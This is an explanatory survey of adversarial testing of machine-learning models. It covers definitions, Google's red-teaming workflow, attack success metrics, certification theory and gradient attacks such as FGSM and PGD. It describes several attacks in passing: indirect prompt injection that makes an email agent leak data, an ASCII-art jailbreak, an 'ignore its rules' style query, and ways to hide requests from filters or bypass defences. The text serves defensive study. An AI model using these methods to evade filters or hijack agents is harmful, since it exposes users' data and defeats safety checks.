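# Adversarial Input Testing of Machine-Learning Models, and the Tools for Automating It on Google Cloud, Azure and AWS

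## What adversarial input testing is

Adversarial input testing is the practice of searching for inputs that make a machine-learning model give wrong, unsafe or unpredictable outputs. An *adversarial input* is one that someone has chosen or altered to cause such a failure. Testers use the failures they find to retrain the model, change the software around it, or build a filter that catches similar inputs later. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates early demonstrations against spam filters to 2004 and the first effective attacks on neural networks to 2013. Testers now apply the same idea to chatbots and to software agents that act on a user's behalf.

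Ordinary evaluation estimates how often a model is right on the inputs it will usually receive. Developers run the model on a held-out test set that resembles expected use and report a score such as accuracy, the share of correct answers. In an adversarial test, the tester picks inputs for their difficulty instead of their resemblance to expected use. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a public guide for developers, recommends test data that could draw out problematic output, including edge cases and inputs unlike the training data. If a model fails on 5% of a representative test set, it will probably fail on about 5% of real inputs. A 5% failure rate on an adversarial test doesn't support such an estimate, but the test does show that failures exist and which inputs cause them.

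*Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) compares a network's accuracy on unmodified and rotated images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.26% of the unmodified test images correctly, but its accuracy on rotated ones fell to 96.23% at a setting of 30 degrees and to 57.04% at 90 degrees. Training on rotated images as well raised the 90-degree figure to 98.45%. MNIST is old and easy, and people also find sideways digits harder to read, but nobody could have predicted the size of the drop from the network's accuracy on unmodified images.

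### Examples from four kinds of model

In the textbook case for image classifiers, researchers put black and white stickers on real road signs. A classifier misread the signs, though a driver would still have read them correctly.

A fraud detector reads a row of a table, and an attacker cannot change many of the fields in that row. A borrower can misstate an income or ask for a different loan amount, but cannot edit the credit bureau's records. The fields also have to be consistent. The monthly instalment, for example, follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term, and a lender can reject a row that breaks this formula before it reaches the model. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested a loan-default model with two versions of an attack. The first version could change any field, and invalid rows were discarded afterwards, which left an average of 3.7 valid rows with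 a changed prediction. The second version enforced the instalment formula at every step and froze the fields a borrower cannot change, and it produced 2,832.3 such rows with the same limit on the size of each change. A tester who ran only the first version would have wrongly concluded that the model was nearly safe.

For a chatbot, the failure is usually text that the developer's policy forbids. In one attack in the survey by Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The chatbot then answers a request that it refuses when the word is typed normally.

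An *agent* is software that calls a language model repeatedly and turns its outputs into actions, such as sending an email or running code. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test of an email assistant. The conversation contains sensitive information, and the user asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker has written. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the sensitive information to the attacker's address, and fails if the agent only summarises the email. The rule for success is less clear in most chatbot tests, because someone has to decide whether a piece of text counts as harmful.

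### Terms for describing an attack

A *perturbation* is a change to an input that should not change the correct answer. Testers usually keep it below a size limit, written ε. For a classifier f, an input x and its correct label y, the search is for an altered input x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The second condition means that no number in the input changes by more than ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, each value can rise or fall by at most 8, which a person will hardly notice.

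The limit makes less sense for tables. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, notes that a numerically tiny change to a row may alter its meaning or break a business rule. Zeng and colleagues used ε = 0.1 after rescaling the columns, so a numerical field could move by a tenth of its standard deviation, and they call this a stress test rather than a measure of what an attack would cost. The limit makes even less sense for text, which has no continuous scale and where inserting the word "not" can reverse the correct answer.

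Any test result depends on the *threat model*, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, is allowed to change and wants to achieve. In *white-box* testing, the tester has access to the model's internals, including its parameters. In *black-box* testing, the tester can only send inputs and see outputs, as is normal for a customer who rents a model through a cloud service. Many cases fall in between, such as when the tester knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence.

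Reusing an old test set can make a model look more secure than it is, because attacks adapted to that model may succeed where the old ones fail. NIST reports that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a now-outdated Anthropic model from 2024, resisted previously tested attacks on agents much better than its predecessor had. When NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried new attacks developed for the upgraded model, the success rate rose dramatically.

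People often confuse two kinds of attack on language models, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A *jailbreak* is a user's prompt meant to make the model break its safety rules. A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions in the model's input meant to override the developer's. It is *direct* when the user types it, and *indirect* when it arrives in a document, web page or tool result. Direct injection and jailbreaking overlap, since a user may override the developer's instructions to get forbidden output. In indirect injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking, a third party plants the text and the user is often the victim. Indirect injection works because language models take in instructions and data through the same channel.

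### Terms for counting failures

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the number of attacks judged successful divided by the number tried. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, followed the injected instructions in 12 of 20 trials at the shallowest position tested. That is an ASR of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.7% to 78.1%. The agent never took the attacker's action in 20 trials without an injection, so the injected text caused the behaviour. Twenty trials are too few for a precise estimate, and even with zero successes the interval would extend to 16.1%.

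The ASR also depends on how many attempts the tester allows per request. If a single attempt works 10% of the time and attempts are independent, ten attempts will succeed at least once in 65% of cases. A tester could report either figure as the ASR of the same attack on the same model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing figures that measure different things, as these two do.

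The ASR also depends on how outputs are judged. Automated tests of chatbots commonly use a *judge model*, which labels another model's output as a failure or not. In these tests, the judge's mistakes affect the ASR.

The usual measure for classifiers is *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs a classifier still gets right when each is attacked within the threat model. If a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right when they are clean and 400 right under attack, its robust accuracy is 40%. If the tester attacked only the 950 images the classifier initially got right, the ASR is 550 out of 950, or 58%, so robust accuracy and ASR need not add up to 100%.

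Accuracy of either kind is misleading when one class is rare. In one of the card-fraud datasets that Zeng and colleagues use, 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, so a detector that labels every transaction legitimate is 99.83% accurate. They instead report the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks the rare cases above the rest and has a maximum of 1. On the loan data, their neural network scored 0.308 before the attack and 0.105 under the attack that stayed within the lending rules. About a fifth of those loans default, so ranking them at random would score around 0.2.

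A *filter* is a component that inspects inputs or outputs and flags, alters or blocks them; cloud providers often sell it as a guardrail. Its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Even a low rate can make most alarms false when attacks are rare. For example, if a service receives 100,000 requests a day and 100 of them are attacks, a filter that catches 90 of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests will raise 999 false alarms, which is more than nine in ten of its alarms.

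Cloud providers also give such features a release status. Customers can try a feature in *preview* without a service guarantee, while a feature in *general availability* is released for production use.

### Where the subject ends

Adversarial input testing covers inputs that reach a finished model at run time. Data poisoning and model extraction need different tests. In *data poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the training data, so the damage is done before the model is in service. In *model extraction*, or model theft, the attacker sends queries to copy a model or learn its internals, and the outputs may all be correct. Researchers also use "poisoning" to describe planting a document in the collection that a chatbot searches for its answers. That attack belongs with indirect prompt injection, because the model is unchanged and the hostile text arrives with the input.

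It is harder to separate malicious inputs from innocent ones that also cause failures, such as typos, camera noise and rare cases. Ahuja and colleagues show a photograph of a white shark that an image classifier labelled correctly until they flipped it left to right, when the label became "washbasin". Such a failure can happen without an attacker. Google includes inadvertently harmful input in its definition of adversarial testing, whereas Vassilev and colleagues leave failures outside adversarial use to other fields. In practice, malicious and innocent inputs differ in frequency. Testers can estimate the rate of typos from a sample of real traffic, but an attacker who finds one working input can send it repeatedly.

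The methods overlap more than the motives. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by mathematical optimisation. A test suite of crude, innocent-looking edits would have covered some real attacks.

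### The testing cycle in Google's guide

Google sets out a four-step workflow for testing generative models. A tester could use it, for example, on a pharmacy chatbot that must not give dosing advice beyond the label.

The team first decides what counts as a failure. It lists the product's policies, the ways the product could violate each one, and the product's common and uncommon uses. For the pharmacy, one failure is a child's dose that the label does not support. Google also asks for test inputs that vary in wording (length, vocabulary, direct and indirect requests) and subject matter, because a hundred rephrasings of one question test only one thing.

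Next the team finds or builds the test data. Existing datasets can supply a baseline. Where they fall short, Google suggests writing a small seed set by hand, with dozens of examples per category, and expanding it with tools that generate synthetic data. The seeds should look like real traffic and avoid openly toxic language, which existing safety features are likely to catch. The team then checks the set for duplicates, gaps in coverage and noise.

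Google distinguishes two kinds of adversarial query, and the distinction matters most at this stage. *Explicitly adversarial* queries contain policy-violating language or are meant to trick the model, such as a message telling the pharmacy bot to ignore its rules. *Implicitly adversarial* queries look harmless but touch on sensitive matters, such as a parent asking how to divide an adult tablet for a toddler. Google Research (2023) defines the implicit kind slightly differently, as an innocuous input with a harmful output. Under that definition, a tester can't be sure a query is implicitly adversarial until the model has answered it. Implicit queries are also harder for an input filter to catch, because their wording may contain nothing to flag.

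In the third step, the team runs the queries and labels the outputs by type of failure. Safety classifiers can do much of the labeling automatically, but Google warns that their accuracy may be low for loosely defined categories such as hate speech, and recommends that people check uncertain scores. Human raters' labels also vary with their backgrounds and beliefs, so raters need written guidelines.

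In the last step, the team writes a report with safety rates and examples of bad failures. The team uses it to fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples), add filters or blocklists, and decide whether to launch.

This workflow fixes the queries before the model answers any of them. In automated red teaming, software plays the adversary, and an attacker model rewrites its prompts according to how the target responded and how the judge scored the response. The fixed set takes fewer resources to repeat and makes two versions of a product easier to compare, but it will miss anything its writers did not think of, which is why the upgraded Sonnet looked safer than it was.

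### Testing and filtering

Testing happens offline, on inputs that the tester supplies, and produces a list of failures. This differs from filtering, which screens the inputs that outside users send at run time. A filter stops some attacks but doesn't change the model, so an attack that gets past it can still exploit the same weakness.

Developers can use test failures to train the filter and set its threshold. Testers can see what people are trying from logs of blocked and suspicious requests, which also make good seeds for the next round of tests. The filter also needs adversarial testing. Vassilev and colleagues note that detection systems can be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

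Some failures call for repair instead. On the loan data, Zeng and colleagues tried a simple cleaning step, pulling extreme values back to within three standard deviations of the average. The score under attack stayed at 0.105, which is unsurprising, since a change of a tenth of a standard deviation seldom makes a value extreme. Retraining the network on adversarial examples raised the score to 0.316. Google DeepMind takes a similar approach with Gemini. Its researchers found manual searching too slow, so they built an automated system to attack the model continually (Google DeepMind, 2025), and SecurityWeek reports that they fine-tune the model on the attacks that succeed. None of these repairs is complete, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

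The evidence for claims about these methods varies in kind and quality. A theorem covers every attack that fits its assumptions, but real attacks may not fit them. Controlled experiments can prove that a weakness exists and compare defences under equal conditions. However, an attack may fail only because the attacker was weak, and Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations may understate what people with more time or luck could find. A cloud provider's documentation is the best authority on what its product offers but poor evidence of how well the product works. Outsiders can assess that by testing the live service, though their results may not hold after the provider changes it. Reports from practitioners show which attacks occur outside the laboratory, but usually lack the totals needed to calculate a rate.

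## What theory proves about adversarial inputs

Mathematically, the search for an adversarial input is an optimisation problem. A classifier with parameters θ has a *loss* L(θ, x, y), a number that is small when the model gives the correct label y a high probability and large when it doesn't. Training adjusts θ to make the loss small. A tester leaves θ alone and looks for the perturbation δ that makes the loss as large as possible within the size limit:

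maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The tester wants a wrong label, but labels change abruptly, so the tester works with the loss, which changes gradually. With white-box access, the tester can compute the loss's gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step based on this gradient, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones.

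Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack inside the training problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The developer attacks each training example, updates the model's parameters on the attacked version, and repeats. If the worst-case loss for an input is small enough, no allowed perturbation can change the label the model assigns to it, whatever method the attacker uses.

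Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The loss has many local maxima, and a gradient search stops at one of them. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that attacks using only gradients won't do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

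Attacking a model gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because a better attack might find more failures. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained a network that kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack, so its true robust accuracy is at most 46%.

### Why small changes can have large effects

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who wants a lower score subtracts ε from every feature with a positive weight and adds ε to every feature with a negative one. Each change lowers the score only slightly, but together they lower it by ε × m × n, where n is the number of features and m is the average size of the weights.

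If a linear model has 1,000 features with weights of size 0.1, changing each feature by ε = 0.02 can shift the score by 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 2, which takes a score of +1 to −1. In logistic regression, that lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.73 to 0.27, so the label flips. With only ten features, the same ε would shift the score by at most 0.02.

Random noise is much weaker. If each of the 1,000 features moves up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.06. A tester who only adds random noise will almost never find this failure.

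Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. A pixel change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits.

For linear models, it is proven that no other perturbation within the limit shifts the score further than FGSM's. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that FGSM also works on deep networks because they are nearly linear. They argued that developers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, and they took FGSM's success as support. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many different linear pieces of the network, and that these pieces tend to be more densely packed along FGSM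 directions than along random ones. Linearity around each input therefore can't be why FGSM works on these networks.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that the cause lies in the data. Images contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't perceive. A model trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, and an attacker can alter the faint ones without changing what a person sees.

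Here, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, and the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is *useful* if y × f(x) is positive on average, and *robustly useful* if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each input. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called *non-robust*.

The best evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" comes from a training set that looks mislabelled. The researchers chose a new class at random for each CIFAR-10 image, perturbed the image slightly until an existing model assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture that still obviously showed a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

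In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would consistently learn the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real images.

This would also explain *transfer*, the tendency of attacks built on one model to fool another. Two models trained separately on similar data will pick up similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that attacks transferred most readily to the architectures that learned most from the mislabelled set. Transfer lets a black-box tester build attacks on their own model and then send them to the target.

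The features account is incomplete, as its authors acknowledge. They cite adversarial examples from Preetum Nakkiran that don't exploit useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats such examples as a separate kind, which it calls "adversarial bugs". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the faint patterns should count as useful. As *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises the argument, the patterns help only when a model learns from labelled examples.

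More recent work looks at how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. For example, ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. The features overlap, but this does little harm on natural images because few features are active at once. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that an attacker can activate combinations of features that natural data never produces, so that the overlaps add up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18 that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

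The two ideas may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarially trained models drop non-robust features, and suggests that the remaining features overlap less as a result. But according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), researchers still have no consensus on why adversarial examples exist and no strong universal defence.

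### Certifying that no attack exists

A *certificate* is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the model's prediction for a particular input. A failed attack does not provide such a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* how to obtain certificates for large networks without analysing their internals.

*Randomized smoothing* replaces the original classifier f with a new one, g. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel. If f gives the top label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, then g gives the same label to every input within the radius

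R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The radius is measured in the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, rather than in the measure of size used above.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value by 0.64 or 100 values by 0.064 each, and g would still return the same label.

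The proof is based on the worst case for f. Of all classifiers that give the top label to 90% of the noisy copies, the one most vulnerable to a shift in direction δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. That boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the original image, because 90% of the noise falls on the near side. An attacker has to move the image all the way to the boundary, a distance of 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64, before the top label's share falls to one half. No other f with the same p is more vulnerable. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

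In practice nobody knows p exactly, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies (100 in the paper) and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on a much larger number (100,000) and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on p from that count.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

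If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.897 and the certified radius falls slightly, to 0.63. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. The computation is also slow, taking 110 seconds to certify one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as both correctly classified and robust at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which also obscures the object in the picture. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 67% for the smoothed classifier they used at radius 0.5 and 44% for the one they used at radius 3.

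### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which would be certified everywhere but useless. Researchers avoid this problem by counting only correct predictions, which they can identify because their test images are labeled. A deployed system has no such labels, and it may certify the wrong answer if an attacker altered the image before it arrived.

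The protection a radius gives also depends on how the size of a change is measured. A 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers. If an attacker may change all of them at once, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees safety only up to about 0.0017 per number, less than half a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ε of 8 steps discussed earlier is about 19 times larger. Rotating an image slightly can also exceed the radius because it changes many pixels at once, even though the content stays recognisable.

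An attacker can also try to make the procedure abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation just inside the true radius can bring the top label's share close to one half, so the procedure often declines to answer. Abstention alone may do enough harm in a content filter or a car's camera. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to rule out areas to search, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

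A missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes certificates as sound but not complete, meaning some stable inputs don't get one. According to the paper, methods that need the model's internals typically suit only smaller networks of known design in practice, while smoothing works on any model but needs many runs per input.

### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

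Smoothing now relies on much larger models. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses an image-generating model with 552 million parameters to remove the noise from ImageNet pictures, then labels them with a classifier of 305 million parameters. It normally draws 10,000 noisy copies per certificate. Its contribution is to vary the noise level, σ, with the input. A single σ forces a developer to choose between good results at small radii and good results at large ones, and the paper reports strong results at both with a modest increase in computation.

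*LipNeXt* (2026) builds a network whose outputs provably cannot change faster than a fixed rate. If each class score can change by at most 1 per unit of ℓ2 distance, and the top class leads by 2, no perturbation smaller than 1 can close the gap. The guarantee needs no random sampling. With about a billion parameters, LipNeXt beat earlier certified accuracy on ImageNet by 8% at radius 1 and by 3% at radius 36/255, although critics had objected that such networks perform poorly on that dataset.

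The highest figures come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 86.1% at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3. The best earlier method in its comparison scored 69.8% and 29.2%. These radii use the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. An ℓ1 radius is easier to certify than an equal ℓ2 radius because it covers fewer possible changes. For example, changing 100 values by 0.1 each has an ℓ2 size of 1 but an ℓ1 size of 10.

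The result also calls for caution because the method replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation. Its figures are guarantees only if the proof accounts for the approximation error. Accuracy falls by just five points while the radius grows sixfold, which is a small enough drop to warrant an independent check.

### Why near-perfect detection is a suspicious claim

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2. Detecting an adversarial input is therefore little easier than classifying it correctly, even though a detector only has to flag the input.

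Here, a *detector* is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. The new classifier takes an input that an attacker has moved by up to ε/2 and runs the detector on it. If the detector returns a label, the classifier uses that label. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the input for a point that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that point.

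The search always succeeds, because the clean image lies within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. The search may find another point first, but that point is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean image. Within that distance the detector never gives a wrong label, so the answer is right. However, the search is far too slow to run on a real network.

Even so, the theorem is a useful check on published claims. Suppose a vendor claims that, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, its detector misses 2% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean images, while the underlying classifier gets 5% of clean images wrong. Together, these errors affect at most 8% of images, so the system handles at least 92% correctly. If the claim is true, Tramèr's theorem implies that someone could build a slow classifier with 92% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier he knew of in 2021, without extra training data,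 reached about 79%.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One detector's claimed accuracy was 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, while the best classifier scored 30% at half that distance. None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and later researchers broke several of the detectors with stronger attacks.

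Tramèr can't rule out that slow classifiers might be more robust than fast ones, but he argues that robustness is limited by a lack of data, not computing power. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, and its failures occur on new images. His construction needs no more training data than the original detector, so it would still be surprising if a claim of near-perfect detection were true.

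The theorem applies only to claims about every attack within ε, so a detector may well catch 99% of a fixed list of known attacks. The proof also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. The usual measure for a sticker or patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not satisfy it.

### Limits on filters for language models

An attacker can send a chatbot any prompt, with no bound ε on its distance from a given input. Results about prompt filters therefore rely on limits on computation instead of distance. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no fast filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones.

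The proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, a cryptographic tool that hides a message until the reader has done a set amount of computation. A puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a long chain of steps that extra processors can't shorten. The attacker hides a harmful request behind such a puzzle, inside what looks like the natural variation of innocent prompts. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and act on the request, but a much faster filter can't tell that the request is there.

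The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide something in, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals once in service. These limits on the filter are realistic, since a filter as large as the model would roughly double the cost of each request, and customers often can't see inside the models they rent.

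The least realistic part of the proof is the model, which Ball and colleagues construct to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. They admit that this behaviour may be contrived, but point to cryptography, where flaws that once looked artificial have led to real thefts, including one of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a fair reason to take the theorem seriously, but their conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety goes further than the proof. The theorem rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but doesn't establish how well a particular filter works on a particular chatbot.

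Output filters have more information than input filters because they see both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues prove a limit for output filters too, even those that run longer than the model. But the proof requires harm that is itself hard to recognise, such as a long business plan whose recommendations quietly exclude certain customers. If the harm is easy to check, as when an email assistant sends private data to an unknown address, they accept that an output filter is trivial to build.

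### Which inputs will arrive

Nobody can work out from a theorem which inputs a deployed system will meet. Cohen and colleagues calculated their ImageNet figures on a sample of 500 test images, so the figures estimate how often the method would certify similar photographs. A shop whose customers upload dark, blurred phone pictures would get a different figure and would have to measure it on those pictures.

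Attackers are even harder to predict. The people who evaded the commercial phishing detector cropped and masked their images, which can change thousands of pixels by far more than a certified radius allows. Ball and colleagues prove that an attacker could use a puzzle to hide a request from a fast filter, but rewording the request may be enough for a real attacker.

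## Experiments that search for inputs a classifier gets wrong

A classifier's measured robust accuracy depends on how well the attack searches for adversarial inputs, because a weak attack misses some of them. Researchers have repeatedly published high robust accuracies that later fell to almost zero under a better attack.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method computes the altered image in one step:

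x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, and "sign" reduces each gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel changes by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues found that an early deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, which may be a poor guide once the pixels have moved. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

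x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α × sign(∇L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)))

α is the step size. Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the size limit back to the nearest point within it. When the limit is on the largest change to any feature, projection simply clips each feature to within ε of its original value.

Suppose a classifier has two features and ε = 1. Let u and v be the changes to the features, and suppose that they raise the loss by 2u + v − 3uv and that the label flips once the rise exceeds 3.5. The gradient is 2 − 3v for u and 1 − 3u for v. Both are positive at the original input, so FGSM sets u = v = 1. The rise there is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, and the attack fails. PGD with a step size of 0.5 does better:

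| Step | (u, v) before projection | (u, v) after projection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | (1.5, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 3 |
| 4 | (1.5, −1) | (1, −1) | 4 |

After the first step the gradient for v is negative, so PGD reverses direction on that feature, and the label flips at step 4.

PGD can also get stuck. From a random start at (−0.5, 0.8), one step and a projection lead to (−1, 1), where the rise is only 2 and every further step points out of the allowed region. Testers therefore restart PGD from several random points and count the attack as successful if any run changes the classifier's label.

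Mądry and colleagues ran attacks of increasing length against a digit classifier they had trained to resist them. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. The longest attack found more than twice as many errors as FGSM.

Weak attacks also produce poor training data. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images at large ε, the networks learned to classify that narrow set of images correctly but had no resistance to PGD.

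### Gradient masking

Gradient searches fail when a model has no useful gradients, even if adversarial inputs exist. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. For example, a developer might round every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classifying an image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged. An attacker can still push a pixel across a rounding threshold, which changes its rounded value by a whole level.

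Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, all from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attackers could get around each cause of masking.

Some defences clean the image with an operation that has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the operation but computed the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. Because a cleaned image is close to the original, this approximation is good enough for an attack that takes many steps. Other defences alter the image at random, so the gradient differs on every run. For these, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. A few defences pass the image through a long optimisation loop, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The researchers bypassed the loop by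 searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

These attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven defences, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the papers combined with their defence. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences without masked gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect masking:

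- FGSM succeeds more often than PGD.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where a gradient search finds none.
- Raising ε does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no size limit still fails on some images.

The last of these can only mean that the attack is broken, because an attacker with no limit could replace the image with a picture of something else. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that automates some of these checks. Before the main tests, it checks for signs of masking, including a large gap between white-box and black-box results.

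### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

Testers used to tune PGD by hand for each model, and bad tuning could lead them to report a defence as stronger than it was. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies PGD's fixed step size and usual loss function as two common causes of its failures.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. If the model scores the correct class 2 and the only other class 1, p is 0.73. Multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it brings p so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then zero, and PGD stops working.

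Croce and Hein's alternative divides one difference in scores by another, so that the scale cancels out:

DLR = −(correct class's score − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change the loss. The loss is positive only when the model picks a wrong class.

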